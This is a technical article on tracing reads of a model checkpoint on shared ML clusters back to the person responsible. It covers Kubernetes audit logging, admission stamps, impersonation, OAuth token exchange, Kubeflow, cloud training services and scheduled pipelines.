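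A user who is root inside a container can switch to any UID there, and the driver would then accept them as that UID's owner. Checking the UID on the host instead would not have let the driver distinguish Maya's container from Piotr's, because Kubernetes has its own cluster-wide identity system and runs all its containers as a single host user.

Friese and colleagues therefore identified the container instead of the user. Linux gives each container its own view of the network, called a network namespace (unrelated to Kubernetes namespaces). Each network namespace has a number that programs inside the container can't change. When a pod starts, a plugin on the node reads this number, looks up the virtual network assigned to the pod's job, and configures the driver to admit the container to that network.

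Watson, Kawafi and colleagues installed this system on Isambard-AI, the UK's national AI supercomputer (*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, 2026). To test it, they gave one container another container's network number and access ID and had it try to listen in. The attempt failed because the first container was in the wrong network namespace.

This is good evidence of which container used the network, but it doesn't identify a person. For that, Friese and colleagues assume that users can act only in the Kubernetes namespaces assigned to them. An investigator likewise has to identify the pod first, then use Kubernetes' own records to find out who launched it.

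A UID in the storage system's records is less useful. The person who built the container image usually chose it, and many images use 0 or 1000. A job's description can also set the UID, so unless the site restricts this setting or translates the container's UIDs, Piotr can enter Maya's UID, 5012, and his reads will appear under it.

### From one request to 64 pods

Maya's job reaches the checkpoint as follows.

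1. Maya uses kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool, to create a job called train-7b in the research namespace. The API server authenticates her, checks her permissions, stores the job and logs the request under her username.
2. The job controller, a program that watches for new jobs, finds train-7b and asks the API server to create 64 pods. The API server logs these requests under the controller's service account.
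3. The pods wait. At 02:10, enough machines come free and the scheduler assigns each pod to a node, under its own username.
4. An agent on each node, the kubelet, starts the containers. It authenticates to the API server as the node.
5. The containers open the checkpoint. They don't need the API server for this, so the Kubernetes audit log has no record of it.

With full logging on, the first step produces an audit event like this one, shortened here:

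```json
{
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-11-06T18:05:11.204518Z",
  "verb": "create",
  "user": {"username": "maya@lab.example"},
  "sourceIPs": ["10.20.4.17"],
  "objectRef": {"resource": "jobs", "namespace": "research",
                "name": "train-7b"},
  "responseObject": {"metadata": {"name": "train-7b",
                                  "uid": "8c1f0b52"}}
}
```

The second step produces 64 events like this:

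```json
{
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-11-06T18:05:11.691027Z",
  "verb": "create",
  "user": {"username":
           "system:serviceaccount:kube-system:job-controller"},
  "objectRef": {"resource": "pods", "namespace": "research"},
  "responseObject": {"metadata": {
    "name": "train-7b-0-x4k2p",
    "uid": "f31a77de",
    "ownerReferences": [{"kind": "Job", "name": "train-7b",
                         "uid": "8c1f0b52", "controller": true}]}}
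}
```

The `uid` here is an identifier that Kubernetes gives each object, not a Unix user ID. The pod's owner reference contains the job's `uid`, 8c1f0b52, so an investigator who knows which pod was on a node at 02:14 can find the job, and then Maya's request. The job's name alone would be weaker evidence, because if Maya deleted train-7b and Piotr created another job with the same name, only the `uid` would distinguish them.

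Some ownership chains are longer. On Isambard-AI, a user hosts a model by creating a RayService, which owns a RayCluster, which owns the pods. The network plugin there follows owner references only one step up, so Watson and colleagues had to mark each RayCluster separately. A script that traces pods to people should follow owner references until it reaches an object with no owner. It also shouldn't assume that the job controller created every job's pods, because Kubernetes' *KEP-4368* introduced a field that hands a job to an external controller.

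Owner references can be false. Kubernetes normally sets them automatically, but users can also set them by hand, as Kubernetes' *Owners and Dependents* explains. A pod and its owner must be in the same namespace, but Piotr also works in research, so he could create a pod that lists Maya's job as its owner. The pod's creation event would show Piotr's username instead of the controller's, so an investigator should check that event before relying on the reference.

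Tracing audit log entries to the request that caused them is slow by hand. In *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness*, Franzil, Armani and colleagues (2025) ran 1,155 actions on a three-node test cluster. Creating a Deployment, an object that keeps copies of a program running, added about 16 further entries to the log on average, most without an explicit link to the original request.

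K8NTEXT uses a machine-learning model to classify each entry by type of action, then groups entries by owner references and similar fields. The model had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false matches) of about 0.98 on the developers' test data. But where no linking field exists, the tool may divide the entries evenly among the candidate actions, which is fine for troubleshooting but not for accusing someone. K8NTEXT also doesn't reconstruct actions on custom objects such as RayClusters, which many machine-learning platforms use.

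### What the audit log keeps

The API server logs nothing until an administrator gives it a policy file, according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*. The policy is a list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request determines how much the API server records. There are four levels:

- **None** records nothing.
- **Metadata** records the username, the time, the action and the object it was aimed at. This is enough to show that Maya created train-7b, but the owner references are missing.
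- **Request** adds the object as the client sent it, including the container image and command in Maya's job and the owner references in the controller's requests.
- **RequestResponse** also adds the object as the API server stored it, with the identifiers and the names that the API server generated for the pods.

For attribution, a site should use the RequestResponse level to log the creation of jobs, pods and any custom objects that cause pods to be created. The Metadata level is enough for most other requests. It is also safer for Secrets, which hold passwords and tokens, because a full record would copy their contents into the log.

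The order of the rules matters too. Administrators often exclude Kubernetes' own service accounts to save space. If such a rule comes first, the log omits all of the job controller's pod creations, which link pods to jobs.

The `user` field is more reliable than some others because the API server has authenticated the name in it. If a service made the request under Maya's name, that field contains the service's name and another contains Maya's. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns that the client supplies the description of its own software and can invent every source address except the last in the list.

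Kubernetes does not by default record an object's creator in the object, according to *Record Creation Details*, a sample policy for the Kyverno policy tool. If auditing is also off, an investigator could find train-7b still running and have no way to tell who started it.

Sampling log entries does almost as much harm. The audit policy has no sampling option, but the software that collects logs sometimes keeps only a fraction of entries to reduce costs. If it keeps one in ten at random, it will keep about six of the 64 pod creation entries, with a 90 percent chance of dropping the entry with Maya's name.

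The API server can also lose entries when it is busy. When it sends events to an outside service, by default it holds up to 10,000 in a buffer and drops new ones when the buffer is full. Writing to a local file is safer, because by default each request waits until the API server has logged it. A stricter mode rejects a request if the API server fails to log its arrival, but then a fault in the logging system can stop everyone's work. A site that doesn't want that risk should at least set an alert on the API server's count of dropped events.

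A local file has a size limit, though, and the API server deletes old files to stay under it. One of Kubernetes' sizing examples uses 200 audit events a second. Franzil and colleagues printed an entry of 4,700 characters for the creation of a Deployment. If every event were that long, the API server would write nearly 1 MB a second. With files of 100 MB and a limit of ten old ones, it would delete Maya's entry about twenty minutes after she submitted the job, more than seven hours before the reads. Most entries are shorter, but a site still can't rely on the local file and should copy entries to separate storage as they arrive.

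The site should keep log entries for at least as long as a job can wait and run, plus the time it might take to discover a theft. If a training run lasts six weeks and the site keeps its logs for 30 days, the record of who created the job expires while the job is still running.

### Stamping the requester on the job

The requester's name would be easier to find if it were stored in the job. Chantrel (2020), in *How to retrieve logged username who creates new Custom Resource*, asked how a controller could add the current user's name to a new object. A controller can't do this reliably by itself because it only finds the object after the user's request has finished. The reply recommended an admission webhook, a service that the API server calls before it stores an object, while the requester's identity is still available.

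When someone creates an object, Kyverno's sample policy copies the authenticated user's details into an annotation, a named piece of text attached to the object. Administrators can also write such a policy in Kubernetes itself, without a separate service. Kubernetes' *Mutating Admission Policy* lists this feature as stable from version 1.36, and the policy can use the request's attributes, including the username.

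Unlike this kind of stamp, a label that users write themselves isn't evidence of who created the job, even if it is usually right. Many sites ask people to put a label such as `owner: maya` in their job descriptions, which is useful for dividing up costs. But Piotr can also write `owner: maya`, and the API server will accept it.

To make a stamp that can serve as evidence, a site should do the following.

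- **Overwrite any existing value.** Watson and colleagues' policy for marking RayClusters adds an annotation only if there isn't one already. That makes sense for a network setting, but if a policy for usernames did the same, Piotr could fill in Maya's name first.
- **Stamp the job, not just its pods.** The job controller creates the pods, so a policy that stamps only pods would record the controller every time. The policy can also copy Maya's name into the job's pod template, the part of the job that describes its pods, so that each pod inherits it. If someone creates a pod directly, the policy should stamp it with that person's name.
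- **Reject later changes.** A second rule in Kyverno's policy refuses any update that alters or removes the annotation. As written, it also appears to refuse updates to objects that predate the policy and so have no stamp, so it is worth trying on a test cluster first. The rule should protect the copy in the pod template too, because users can edit a template's annotations while a job is suspended.
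- **Refuse jobs that the policy can't stamp.** Otherwise, anyone who submits a job while the policy is failing gets an unstamped one.
- **Restrict who can edit the policy, and log every change to it.** Someone who can switch it off for a minute can create a job with any name on it.

The annotation records whoever made the request, which isn't always the person who wanted the job. When the deployment tool Argo CD creates an object, the annotation contains the tool's service account, as Zoller (2023) shows.

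Deleting an object also deletes its stamp. On Isambard-AI, finished workflows kept their network numbers until the cluster ran short of them, so Watson and colleagues set workflows to delete themselves after a time. They plan to look into an archive so that the work remains auditable. The audit log can also preserve the stamp, but only at the RequestResponse level, because the API server records the request body as it was before the stamp was added.

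### Personal namespaces and Slurm

A site can also give each person a namespace. If only Maya can create objects in a namespace called maya, the name identifies her on every job and pod there. Owner references can't cross namespaces, so a job and its pods are always in the same one. Monitoring tools on the nodes usually record a pod's namespace too, so her name can appear in data that contains neither audit log entries nor a stamp.

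The main drawback of personal namespaces is inconvenience. Each one needs its own permissions, limits and access to data, and people who work on the same job need somewhere to share it. How reliably a namespace identifies a job's creator also depends on who had access when the job was created. If Maya let Piotr into her namespace for an afternoon, his jobs from that afternoon look like hers. So do any pods created there by software that can create pods across the whole cluster. A site that uses personal namespaces should therefore keep a history of who had access to them.

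A more radical option is to run Kubernetes work through Slurm, so that the Unix user ID identifies people again. Chazapis, Maliaroudakis and colleagues (2024), in *Running Cloud-native Workloads on HPC with High-Performance Kubernetes*, built a system in which each user runs a private copy of Kubernetes without root access. A modified kubelet turns each pod into a Slurm script, and Slurm decides when and where to run it. Maya's pods then appear in Slurm's queue and accounting under UID 5012, like her other jobs. The researchers used the system to run a standard data-processing benchmark, multi-step workflows and distributed training.

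This system doesn't support one common way of addressing services inside a cluster, and it requires administrators to configure the container software. Maya administers her own Kubernetes and can change its audit log and stamps, so only Slurm's records count as evidence. If she gives Piotr the credentials for her private cluster, his pods run under her UID.

Some products run Slurm inside Kubernetes, including CoreWeave's SUNK, which Chazapis and colleagues describe. With these, Slurm may record a job as Maya's while the Kubernetes audit log shows only the software that created the pods, so an investigator needs both sets of records. Watson and colleagues warn that another such project, Slinky, makes it harder to keep accounting consistent between Slurm and Kubernetes.

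People who only want containers may not need Kubernetes. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a cluster where Slurm starts containers with Enroot, which runs entirely as the calling user. *Sarus Suite* (2026) describes a similar approach with Podman, in which programs inside the containers remain visible to Slurm and the host.

| Method | Where the requester's name is | Main cost | Who could falsify it |
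|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | The entry for the job's creation | Storage, and work to follow the references | Anyone with her credential; anyone who can edit the log or its policy |
| Stamp at admission | The job and its pods, until someone deletes them | A policy that can block new jobs if it fails | Anyone with her credential; anyone who can edit the policy |
| Personal namespace | Every object in the namespace | More permissions to manage, and awkward sharing | Anyone who can create objects there |
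| Kubernetes through Slurm | Slurm's accounting, and the processes' UID | Missing features, and a private Kubernetes for each user | Anyone who can submit to Slurm as her, or who has her private cluster's credentials |

For most sites that already run Kubernetes, using the audit log and the stamp together is probably best. The stamp quickly shows who created a job while the job exists, and the log preserves that information afterwards. If the two don't match, someone has tampered with one of them or the policy has a fault.

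### Commands run inside a live pod

All these methods identify the person who created the job, but anyone with the right permission can use `kubectl exec` to open a shell in one of its running pods. Suppose Piotr does this in one of Maya's pods at 02:12. His shell will usually run under the same UID as her program, with the same service account and the same access to the checkpoint. If he copies the checkpoint, the storage system's records will look as though her job read it.

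The audit log should have an event for the session:

```json
{
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-11-07T02:12:40.118334Z",
  "verb": "get",
  "user": {"username": "piotr@lab.example"},
  "sourceIPs": ["10.20.4.31"],
  "requestURI": "/api/v1/namespaces/research/pods/train-7b-0-x4k2p/exec?command=bash&stdin=true&tty=true",
  "objectRef": {"resource": "pods", "subresource": "exec",
                "namespace": "research", "name": "train-7b-0-x4k2p"}
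}
```

This event records Piotr's identity, the pod, the time and the first command, bash. Even at the most detailed audit level, it doesn't include what he typed into the shell, what appeared on his screen or which files he opened. Any program he started in the background may have kept running after he disconnected. The event therefore shows that he could have read the checkpoint through Maya's pod, but not whether he did.

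The first command is sometimes enough to show what a person did. For example, `kubectl cp` copies files out of a pod by running the archiving program tar through exec, so the event contains tar and the path of the files. If the person opens a shell first and copies the files from there, the event doesn't include those details.

An audit rule that lists only "pods" doesn't record exec sessions, because exec is a separate subresource. Recent versions of kubectl use the verb "get" for exec and older versions use "create", so a search for only one verb will miss some sessions.

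Security tools on the nodes can record what happens inside a pod, but often can't identify the person responsible. A user of OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, complained to Red Hat that opening a debugging session on a node set off many alerts that identified the pod but not the person. The person's name was in the audit log. An investigator has to match the alerts to the log entries by pod name and time, which becomes ambiguous if two people had sessions open in the same pod.

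People can also enter a pod without producing an exec event. An administrator with root on the node can enter a container without a request to the API server. Franzil and colleagues note that Falco, a widely used security tool, does not detect people who reach pods through Kubernetes' built-in proxies. For jobs that can read model weights, the simplest protection is to deny exec and proxy access by default and grant it to named people for a limited time. If nobody had such access at 02:14 and no administrator was on the node, the investigator has much better grounds for attributing the reads to the program that Maya submitted.

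## Letting an ML platform act for a user

Many researchers launch jobs from a web page instead of typing sbatch or kubectl. They choose a model and a number of machines, and the program behind the page, called the platform, submits the job to the cluster. Suppose Maya starts train-7b at 18:05 through a platform called the portal. The cluster receives the request from the portal, which makes similar requests for 40 other people. Tracing the reads at 02:14 to Maya then depends on how the portal passed on her name.

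### Three designs

The portal can use its own account. It logs Maya in, checks that she may start the job, creates the job as `system:serviceaccount:platform:portal`, and adds a row to its own database linking the job to her. This is the easiest design to build, since researchers need no permissions on the cluster. However, the cluster's log records only the portal's account, so tracing the job to Maya depends on that row. The row should include the job's `uid`, because otherwise an investigator has to match the two records by time. A bug in the portal's permission check could also let Piotr start jobs that the cluster would have refused him.

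With impersonation, the portal authenticates as itself but asks the cluster to treat the request as Maya's. The cluster then applies her permissions.

With delegation, the portal presents a credential that names both Maya and the portal. A login service issues this credential, normally after the portal sends it a token Maya received when she logged in.

| Design | Whose permissions apply | Where Maya's name is | What an intruder who controls the portal can do |
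|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | The portal's | The portal's database | Create jobs and record any name beside them |
| Impersonation | Maya's | The cluster's audit log | Act as anyone the portal may impersonate, at any time |
| Delegation | Maya's, often narrowed | The credential, and the log of any service that records it | Act for people whose tokens the portal holds |

### Impersonation in Kubernetes

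A client impersonates someone by adding headers, which are named lines of text at the top of a web request. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, `Impersonate-User` contains the username, and optional headers add groups, a unique identifier and any extra fields. When the portal sends Maya's job with these headers, the API server does the following:

1. It authenticates the portal by the portal's own credential.
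2. It checks that the portal may impersonate Maya, along with any groups and extra fields in the headers.
3. It replaces the portal's identity with Maya's for the rest of the request.
4. It checks that Maya may create jobs in the research namespace, and creates the job.

People often claim that the original caller vanishes from the log when a service impersonates a user. The audit event for Maya's job, shortened here, shows otherwise:

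```json
{
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-11-06T18:05:11.204518Z",
  "verb": "create",
  "user": {"username": "system:serviceaccount:platform:portal"},
  "impersonatedUser": {"username": "maya@lab.example"},
  "authenticationMetadata": {
    "impersonationConstraint": "impersonate:user-info"},
  "objectRef": {"resource": "jobs", "namespace": "research",
                "name": "train-7b"}
}
```

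The `user` field contains the account that authenticated, and `impersonatedUser` contains Maya's username. Both names are present even at the Metadata level. A sample event in Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025), the design document for a newer form of impersonation, also includes a fingerprint of the certificate that the impersonator used. The fingerprint helps if an account has several certificates and someone has stolen one. The sample event has both names even though the request failed because the impersonated user wasn't allowed to list pods.

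The portal's name is missing elsewhere. Some sites use an outside service to decide permissions, and that service receives only Maya's identity. KEP-5284 lists adding the impersonator's identity there as a non-goal. A policy that stamps the requester on a job can also record only Maya's identity, because the API server has already replaced the portal's by then. The stamp on train-7b would read `maya@lab.example`, as if she had used kubectl. By contrast, a log search that displays only `user` attributes every researcher's jobs to the portal.

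Neither name reaches the running program, because the pods still use the namespace's service account.

The event is also weaker evidence about Maya than about the portal. The portal proved its identity with a credential, but the API server did not verify that Maya was there. In Kubernetes' own example, the cluster refuses a command from a user called clark, who then repeats it while impersonating superman and succeeds. Kubernetes has no list of users, so it couldn't have checked that superman existed. The `impersonatedUser` field therefore records the portal's claim, and an investigator needs the portal's login records to support it.

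The extra fields can make those records easier to find. If the portal puts its own session number in an `Impersonate-Extra-` header, the audit event will contain that number beside Maya's name, so nobody will have to match the two logs by time.

### Limiting what an impersonator can do

Until recently, an administrator could limit which users the portal could impersonate, but not which actions it could take as them. A portal that needed to create Maya's jobs could also open shells in her pods, delete her work and read any Secrets she could read, in every namespace. KEP-5284 notes that, for this reason, Kubernetes' developers strongly advised against letting controllers impersonate anyone.

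Constrained impersonation, which KEP-5284 introduced, splits the grant in two. It first appeared in version 1.35, is in beta and on by default in version 1.36, and should become stable in 1.38. To create Maya's jobs, the portal needs both of these permissions:

- `impersonate:user-info` for the user maya@lab.example
- `impersonate-on:user-info:create` for jobs in the research namespace

Maya must still have permission to create the job, but the portal doesn't need that permission itself. This helps with attribution, because if the portal can create jobs only while impersonating someone, it can't create one without putting a username in the audit log. A programmer who forgets the impersonation header will get an error instead of an anonymous job.

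If a request fails the new checks, the API server falls back to the old `impersonate` permission. This makes upgrades easy because existing permissions keep working, but an administrator who grants the portal the new permissions without removing the old one has restricted nothing. Requests that succeed through the old permission have no `impersonationConstraint` field in their audit events, so a search for events with an `impersonatedUser` but without that field will find the services that still rely on the old permission. The API server also counts these requests in its metrics under the mode `legacy`.

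The portal can combine the two kinds of permission in ways the site didn't intend. Suppose it should create jobs for Maya in the research namespace and read logs for Piotr in the evals namespace. Once it has the four permissions this requires, it can also read logs in evals as Maya and create jobs in research as Piotr, if their own permissions allow it. Kubernetes' developers accepted this because preventing it would have required changing how Kubernetes checks permissions. A site that needs strict separation can run two copies of the portal under different service accounts.

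### Tokens with two names

OAuth is a family of standards that web services use to issue access tokens. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define how a service can exchange one token for another. The portal sends the login service Maya's token, as the subject of the request, and its own token, as the actor. The login service checks both and may return a token with these contents:

```json
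{
  "iss": "https://login.lab.example",
  "aud": "https://jobs.lab.example",
  "exp": 1793991911,
  "sub": "maya@lab.example",
  "act": {"sub": "https://portal.lab.example"}
}
```

The `sub` field names the user, and `act` names the service acting for her. The login service (`iss`) signs the whole token. The token is meant for the job service (`aud`) and expires an hour after Maya pressed the button (`exp`).

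Jones and colleagues use "impersonation" for a token without the `act` field. The service that receives one can't distinguish the portal from Maya, so its log can't show whether she made the request herself. Kubernetes' impersonation headers do identify the portal, because it authenticates separately and the audit log records its name. An investigator who reads that a system "supports impersonation" should therefore find out which kind.

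Delegation gives better evidence of Maya's involvement than Kubernetes' headers do. The portal can get the token above only by using a valid token of Maya's, so her name shows that she, or someone with her credentials, had logged in recently. It doesn't show that she pressed the button, because an intruder who controls the portal can exchange the token of anyone who is logged in. The intruder can't do this for someone who hasn't logged in for two weeks.

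A site can easily lose the portal's name. The actor's token is optional in an exchange, and without it the login service can't issue a delegated token. Even with it, the login service may leave out `act`. The receiving service also has to log the field. The Kubernetes API server, for example, uses only the parts of a token that its administrator has configured it to use, so the portal's name won't appear in the audit log by default. A site can check by making one test request and looking for both names in the receiving service's log.

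The login service should log every exchange, including which service requested it. RFC 8693 lets a site accept exchanges from services that haven't authenticated, but warns that anybody with a stolen token could then trade it for others. An exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so if Maya's original token is revoked, the portal's new one may keep working until it expires.

When a request passes through several services, each can put the previous actor inside its own `act` field. These earlier names are for information only, and services must not use them to decide access. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 has no common rules for extending, preserving or checking such a chain. It proposes an identifier that stays the same throughout a piece of work and, in the stricter versions,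 a signature from each service for its own step. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) also finds that existing standards don't represent delegation consistently. Both documents are drafts, so for now an investigator can rely on the user and the last actor but not on a complete history.

### Where Kubeflow loses the person

Kubeflow is an open-source collection of machine-learning tools for Kubernetes. It includes notebooks, where researchers write and run code in a browser, and pipelines, which run a series of steps as pods. Each user normally has a profile, which is a namespace with one owner and optional contributors who can view or edit its contents.

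Canonical's *Authorisation* describes how the company's Kubeflow distribution handles a request from a user's browser. Here is what happens when Maya creates a notebook.

1. Her browser sends the request to the gateway, the entrance to the cluster, with a login cookie.
2. The gateway has a login service check the cookie, and adds the header `kubeflow-userid: maya@lab.example`.
3. The notebook backend, a program inside the cluster, reads the header and asks the API server whether that user may create notebooks in the namespace.
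4. If the answer is yes, the backend creates the notebook under its own account, which can change resources in any namespace.
5. The notebook's pod runs under the namespace's service account, usually `default-editor`.

This is the own-account design, although the request carries Maya's name until step 4. At that step, the API server's log records the backend as the creator.

The audit log can still record Maya's name, because the permission check in step 3 is itself a request to the API server. The body of this request, called a SubjectAccessReview, contains the username, the action and the namespace. If the audit policy records these reviews at the Request level, her name will appear in an entry just before the one for the notebook's creation. The Metadata level omits it. Limiting the rule to the accounts of Kubeflow's backends should keep the log volume down. No identifier links the review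 to the creation, so the match becomes uncertain if two people press the same button within a second or so.

The notebook backend also writes the username to its own log with each request, as shown by code reproduced in an audit by the security company Ada Logics. That log is worth copying off the cluster and keeping as long as the site keeps the API server's log.

Maya is even harder to identify when she starts work from inside a notebook. According to Kubeflow's documentation for version 1.9, code in the cluster can call the pipeline service with a service account token, which lasts two hours in the documentation's example. If Maya's notebook starts a pipeline this way, the pipeline service receives a request from `system:serviceaccount:research:default-editor` that doesn't include her name. If Piotr is a contributor to her profile, his notebooks there use the same account, so the run could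 be his. An investigator would have to work out which notebook made the call, then check the gateway's log to see who was connected to that notebook at the time.

The run may even have come from another namespace. An administrator can let `default-editor` in one namespace manage pipelines in another, and Kubeflow publishes a rule that does this. An investigator who assumes that only members of a namespace can start runs in it could overlook the person who launched the run.

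Kubeflow also keeps metadata on which runs produced and used which files, which could help identify the run that loaded a checkpoint. However, Kubeflow's *Multi-user Isolation* warns that in Pipelines 2.18.2, anyone who can reach the metadata service can read or modify other users' entries. Version 2.18.1 restricted access, but 2.18.2 reopened it to restore features such as comparing runs. Sites that need to separate their users can keep the restrictions but will lose some of those features. On other sites, investigators can use the metadata for leads but shouldn't rely on it to establish who was responsible.

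### If something else can set the header

Kubeflow's backends trust the `kubeflow-userid` header to identify the user, so correct attribution depends on restricting who can send it. *Standardise JWTs Usage* (Sotirchos, 2024), a proposal to the Kubeflow project, describes how version 1.8 did this. Backends such as the notebook service accepted connections only from the gateway. The pipeline service also had to accept connections from users' pods, so it rejected any of their requests that included the header.

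*Kubeflow Security Audit*, by Ada Logics (Korczynski and Korczynski, 2025), reported that the notebook backend and Katib, Kubeflow's tool for tuning training settings, check only that the header is present and treat any text in it as an authenticated user. The auditors rated the finding critical, but they had run out of time to complete the assessment and said the rating could change considerably.

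The two accounts are compatible. The missing check is harmless if the only way in is through the gateway, which has already authenticated the user. It becomes serious when a network rule is missing or somebody adds a second route for convenience. The auditors also found Kubeflow resources that lacked network policies, the Kubernetes rules on which pods may connect to each other. So the finding shows that one networking mistake could let users impersonate each other, not that they can do so in a typical installation.

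Suppose Piotr finds such a route and sends the notebook backend a request with Maya's username in the header. The API server confirms that Maya may create notebooks, and the backend creates one in her namespace. The SubjectAccessReview and the backend's log both wrongly name Maya, because both take the username from the header. Piotr's request never passed through the gateway, so it isn't in the gateway's log. If that log is complete and has no matching request from Maya, someone probably forged the header.

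Sotirchos proposed that Kubeflow's service mesh, the layer that controls traffic between its programs, verify a signed token on every request and then set the username header from it. The mesh must overwrite any existing value in the header. Otherwise, Piotr could send his own valid token with Maya's name. For a request from a pod, the mesh would put the service account's name in the header, which is accurate but doesn't identify a person.

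A site can test this by sending a request from an ordinary user's pod directly to each backend, with a consenting colleague's name in the header. The backend should refuse it. Both audited programs also have a setting that disables authentication, and the administrator should check that it is off.

Requests made with stolen tokens are harder to detect because they do pass through the gateway. OSV's database entry *CVE-2026-47237* (July 2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker with edit rights in any one namespace take over other users' accounts. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47237*, a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, adds that the attacker could steal tokens from any user of Kubeflow's web interface or APIs. Every user has the necessary rights at sites that create profiles automatically. Version 26.03-rc.1 fixes the flaw. Before a site upgraded, another Kubeflow user with Maya's token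 could have made requests that the gateway logged under her name, so the source address matters too.

Larger organisations may have several gateways. NVIDIA describes a central gateway that handles logins for its internal platforms on two clouds. A local gateway at each cluster then checks the session and passes the user's identity to the applications there. This setup reduced repeated logins by 55 percent. An investigator may therefore find the login record in one cloud and the job record in the other.

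### Cloud training services

Cloud companies sell similar platforms as services. Customers can't change the internals of these platforms, but they can often choose which identity a training job uses.

On Azure Machine Learning, a training job can read data either as the cluster it runs on or as the user. Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services* recommends the cluster's managed identity, an account whose credentials Azure manages, but the job's configuration can select the user's identity instead. The recommended option is convenient for long jobs, but everyone who uses the cluster then reads data under the same account. For work in notebooks, Microsoft recommends the user's identity. A researcher could therefore appear under her own name when she reads a checkpoint from a notebook, and under the cluster's when her training job reads the same checkpoint.

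Giving each researcher a separate managed identity on a shared cluster doesn't necessarily solve this. The code in a job chooses an identity by its ID when it asks for a token, so it appears that Piotr's code could choose Maya's. Azure also uses the cluster's default identity to set up storage mounts, so a checkpoint that a job reads through a mount may not appear under the identity its code selected.

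Some Azure sites store a storage account's key in the platform instead. Microsoft warns that other users with sufficient permissions can retrieve the key. Reads made with it are hard to attribute to a particular job, let alone a person.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has two mechanisms for linking a program's requests to a user. A program on AWS usually works by assuming a role, which is a set of permissions with temporary credentials. Whoever assumes the role can attach a *source identity*, a piece of text such as a username. Nobody can change it during the session, it persists if the program moves to another role, and AWS's audit log records it. A job can therefore use a shared role while each of its requests still carries Maya's name. The name is only as reliable as the program that first set it, so a site should require a source identity and let only the login system set it. The second mechanism,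 *trusted identity propagation*, passes the user's identity from the company's directory to the services that support it, which can then also apply her own permissions. A site has to confirm that its training service and its storage both support this.

On Google Cloud, a person or program can impersonate a service account by obtaining a short-lived token for it. When someone uses that token, the audit log can show both the caller and the service account. For a training job, though, Maya usually attaches a service account when she submits the job, and the running job gets tokens for that account from the machine it is on. The log entries for the job's reads then show only the service account, and her name is in the entry for the job's creation.

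Each job in Databricks, a data and machine-learning platform, has a *run as* setting that names a person or a service account. The job uses that identity's permissions whoever starts it. If Maya's job runs as Maya and Piotr has permission to start it, the data access in any run he starts will appear under her name. This is worse than seeing a service account's name, which at least makes it obvious that the investigator has to look further. The run history should show who started each run, so an investigator should check it before contacting Maya.

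### Tokens that last an hour, jobs that last weeks

A job that carries the user's own identity may need the user's access token after it has expired. Access tokens are short-lived so that a stolen one soon becomes useless, and the sample tokens in RFC 8693 last between one minute and one hour. Maya's expires at 19:05, but her pods start at 02:10 and first need the checkpoint at 02:14. A six-week run would need about a thousand more one-hour tokens, and Maya can't log in for each of them.

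The platform can hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. Jones and colleagues allow for this when a service has to work while the user is away. Domino's data-science platform does this on Azure. After Maya consents once, the platform renews her access token for her workspaces, jobs and scheduled jobs, and hides the refresh token from her code.

Her name then appears on every read for six weeks. But at 02:14 it means only that she gave consent at some point and hasn't withdrawn it. In Domino's arrangement, one consent covers all her work, so the name doesn't identify the job. The platform also stores long-lived credentials for every researcher, which makes it a much more attractive target. AWS's trusted identity propagation can similarly let a training job keep the user's identity after she logs out, for a period that an administrator sets.

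The other common solution is to check the user's identity at submission and then switch to a service account, as Kubeflow does. Kubernetes renews a pod's service account token for as long as the pod runs, so expiry isn't a problem. But the user's name appears only in the submission record.

A site can make the switch much less harmful by creating a new service account for each job. For example, the portal creates an account called `job-8841`, attaches it to `train-7b`, records Maya as the requester, and deletes the account when the job ends. If the storage system accepts that account, reads at 02:14 appear under `job-8841`, and an investigator can find Maya with one lookup instead of guessing among the users of `default-editor`. The site must never reuse an account name. The portal also needs permission to create accounts and give them access to data, so somebody should closely monitor what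 it grants.

Issuing tokens that last for weeks is simpler than any of these, but it's a bad idea for jobs that can read model weights. Any code in the job could copy such a token and use it elsewhere, and reads made with it would appear under Maya's name long after her job had finished.

The choice also affects what happens when someone leaves. If Maya resigns in the third week and the site revokes her refresh token, her run fails at the next renewal, and work that her colleagues depend on may fail with it. An administrator may leave her account active to avoid this, but then new reads keep appearing under a former employee's name. With an account for each job, the site can disable Maya's login immediately and let the run finish. The site should record who took over job-8841 and when, so that nobody later asks Maya about reads made after she left.

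## Attributing jobs started by pipelines, schedules and AI agents

Suppose the job that read the checkpoint at 02:14 was a nightly retraining run, which starts automatically and updates the lab's model with the day's data. A build system, which runs fixed series of steps called pipelines, submitted the job to Kubernetes under an automation account called `retrain-bot`. Even if the cluster's records are all intact, they may lead only to that account. To identify a person, an investigator needs records from outside the cluster, mostly from the service that stores the pipeline's code.

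### Four candidates for one run

The code is in a Git repository on GitHub, a service that stores code and also runs pipelines. People save each change as a commit, push their commits to the shared repository, and merge them into the main branch, which the nightly run uses. The run came about like this:

1. In March, Tomas turned the nightly schedule back on by editing its start time. Someone had disabled it during an outage.
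2. In September, Lena took over `retrain-bot` from a colleague who was leaving.
3. At 16:40 on Friday, Maya committed a change that made the run start from the newest checkpoint instead of a small one from the summer.
4. At 17:25, Piotr approved her change and merged it.
5. At 01:58 on Saturday, GitHub started the run, eight minutes late. The run created a Kubernetes job at 02:03, and the job's pods opened the checkpoint at 02:14.

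| Candidate | In this run | Where the name is | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the code | Maya | The commit | Someone asking why the job read that checkpoint |
| Approver of the change | Piotr | GitHub's review record | An auditor checking that a second person looked at the change |
| Trigger | The schedule, to which GitHub attaches Tomas's name | GitHub's record of the run | Someone asking why the job ran that night |
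| Owner of the account | Lena | The site's own list of automation accounts | A responder who has to stop the job |

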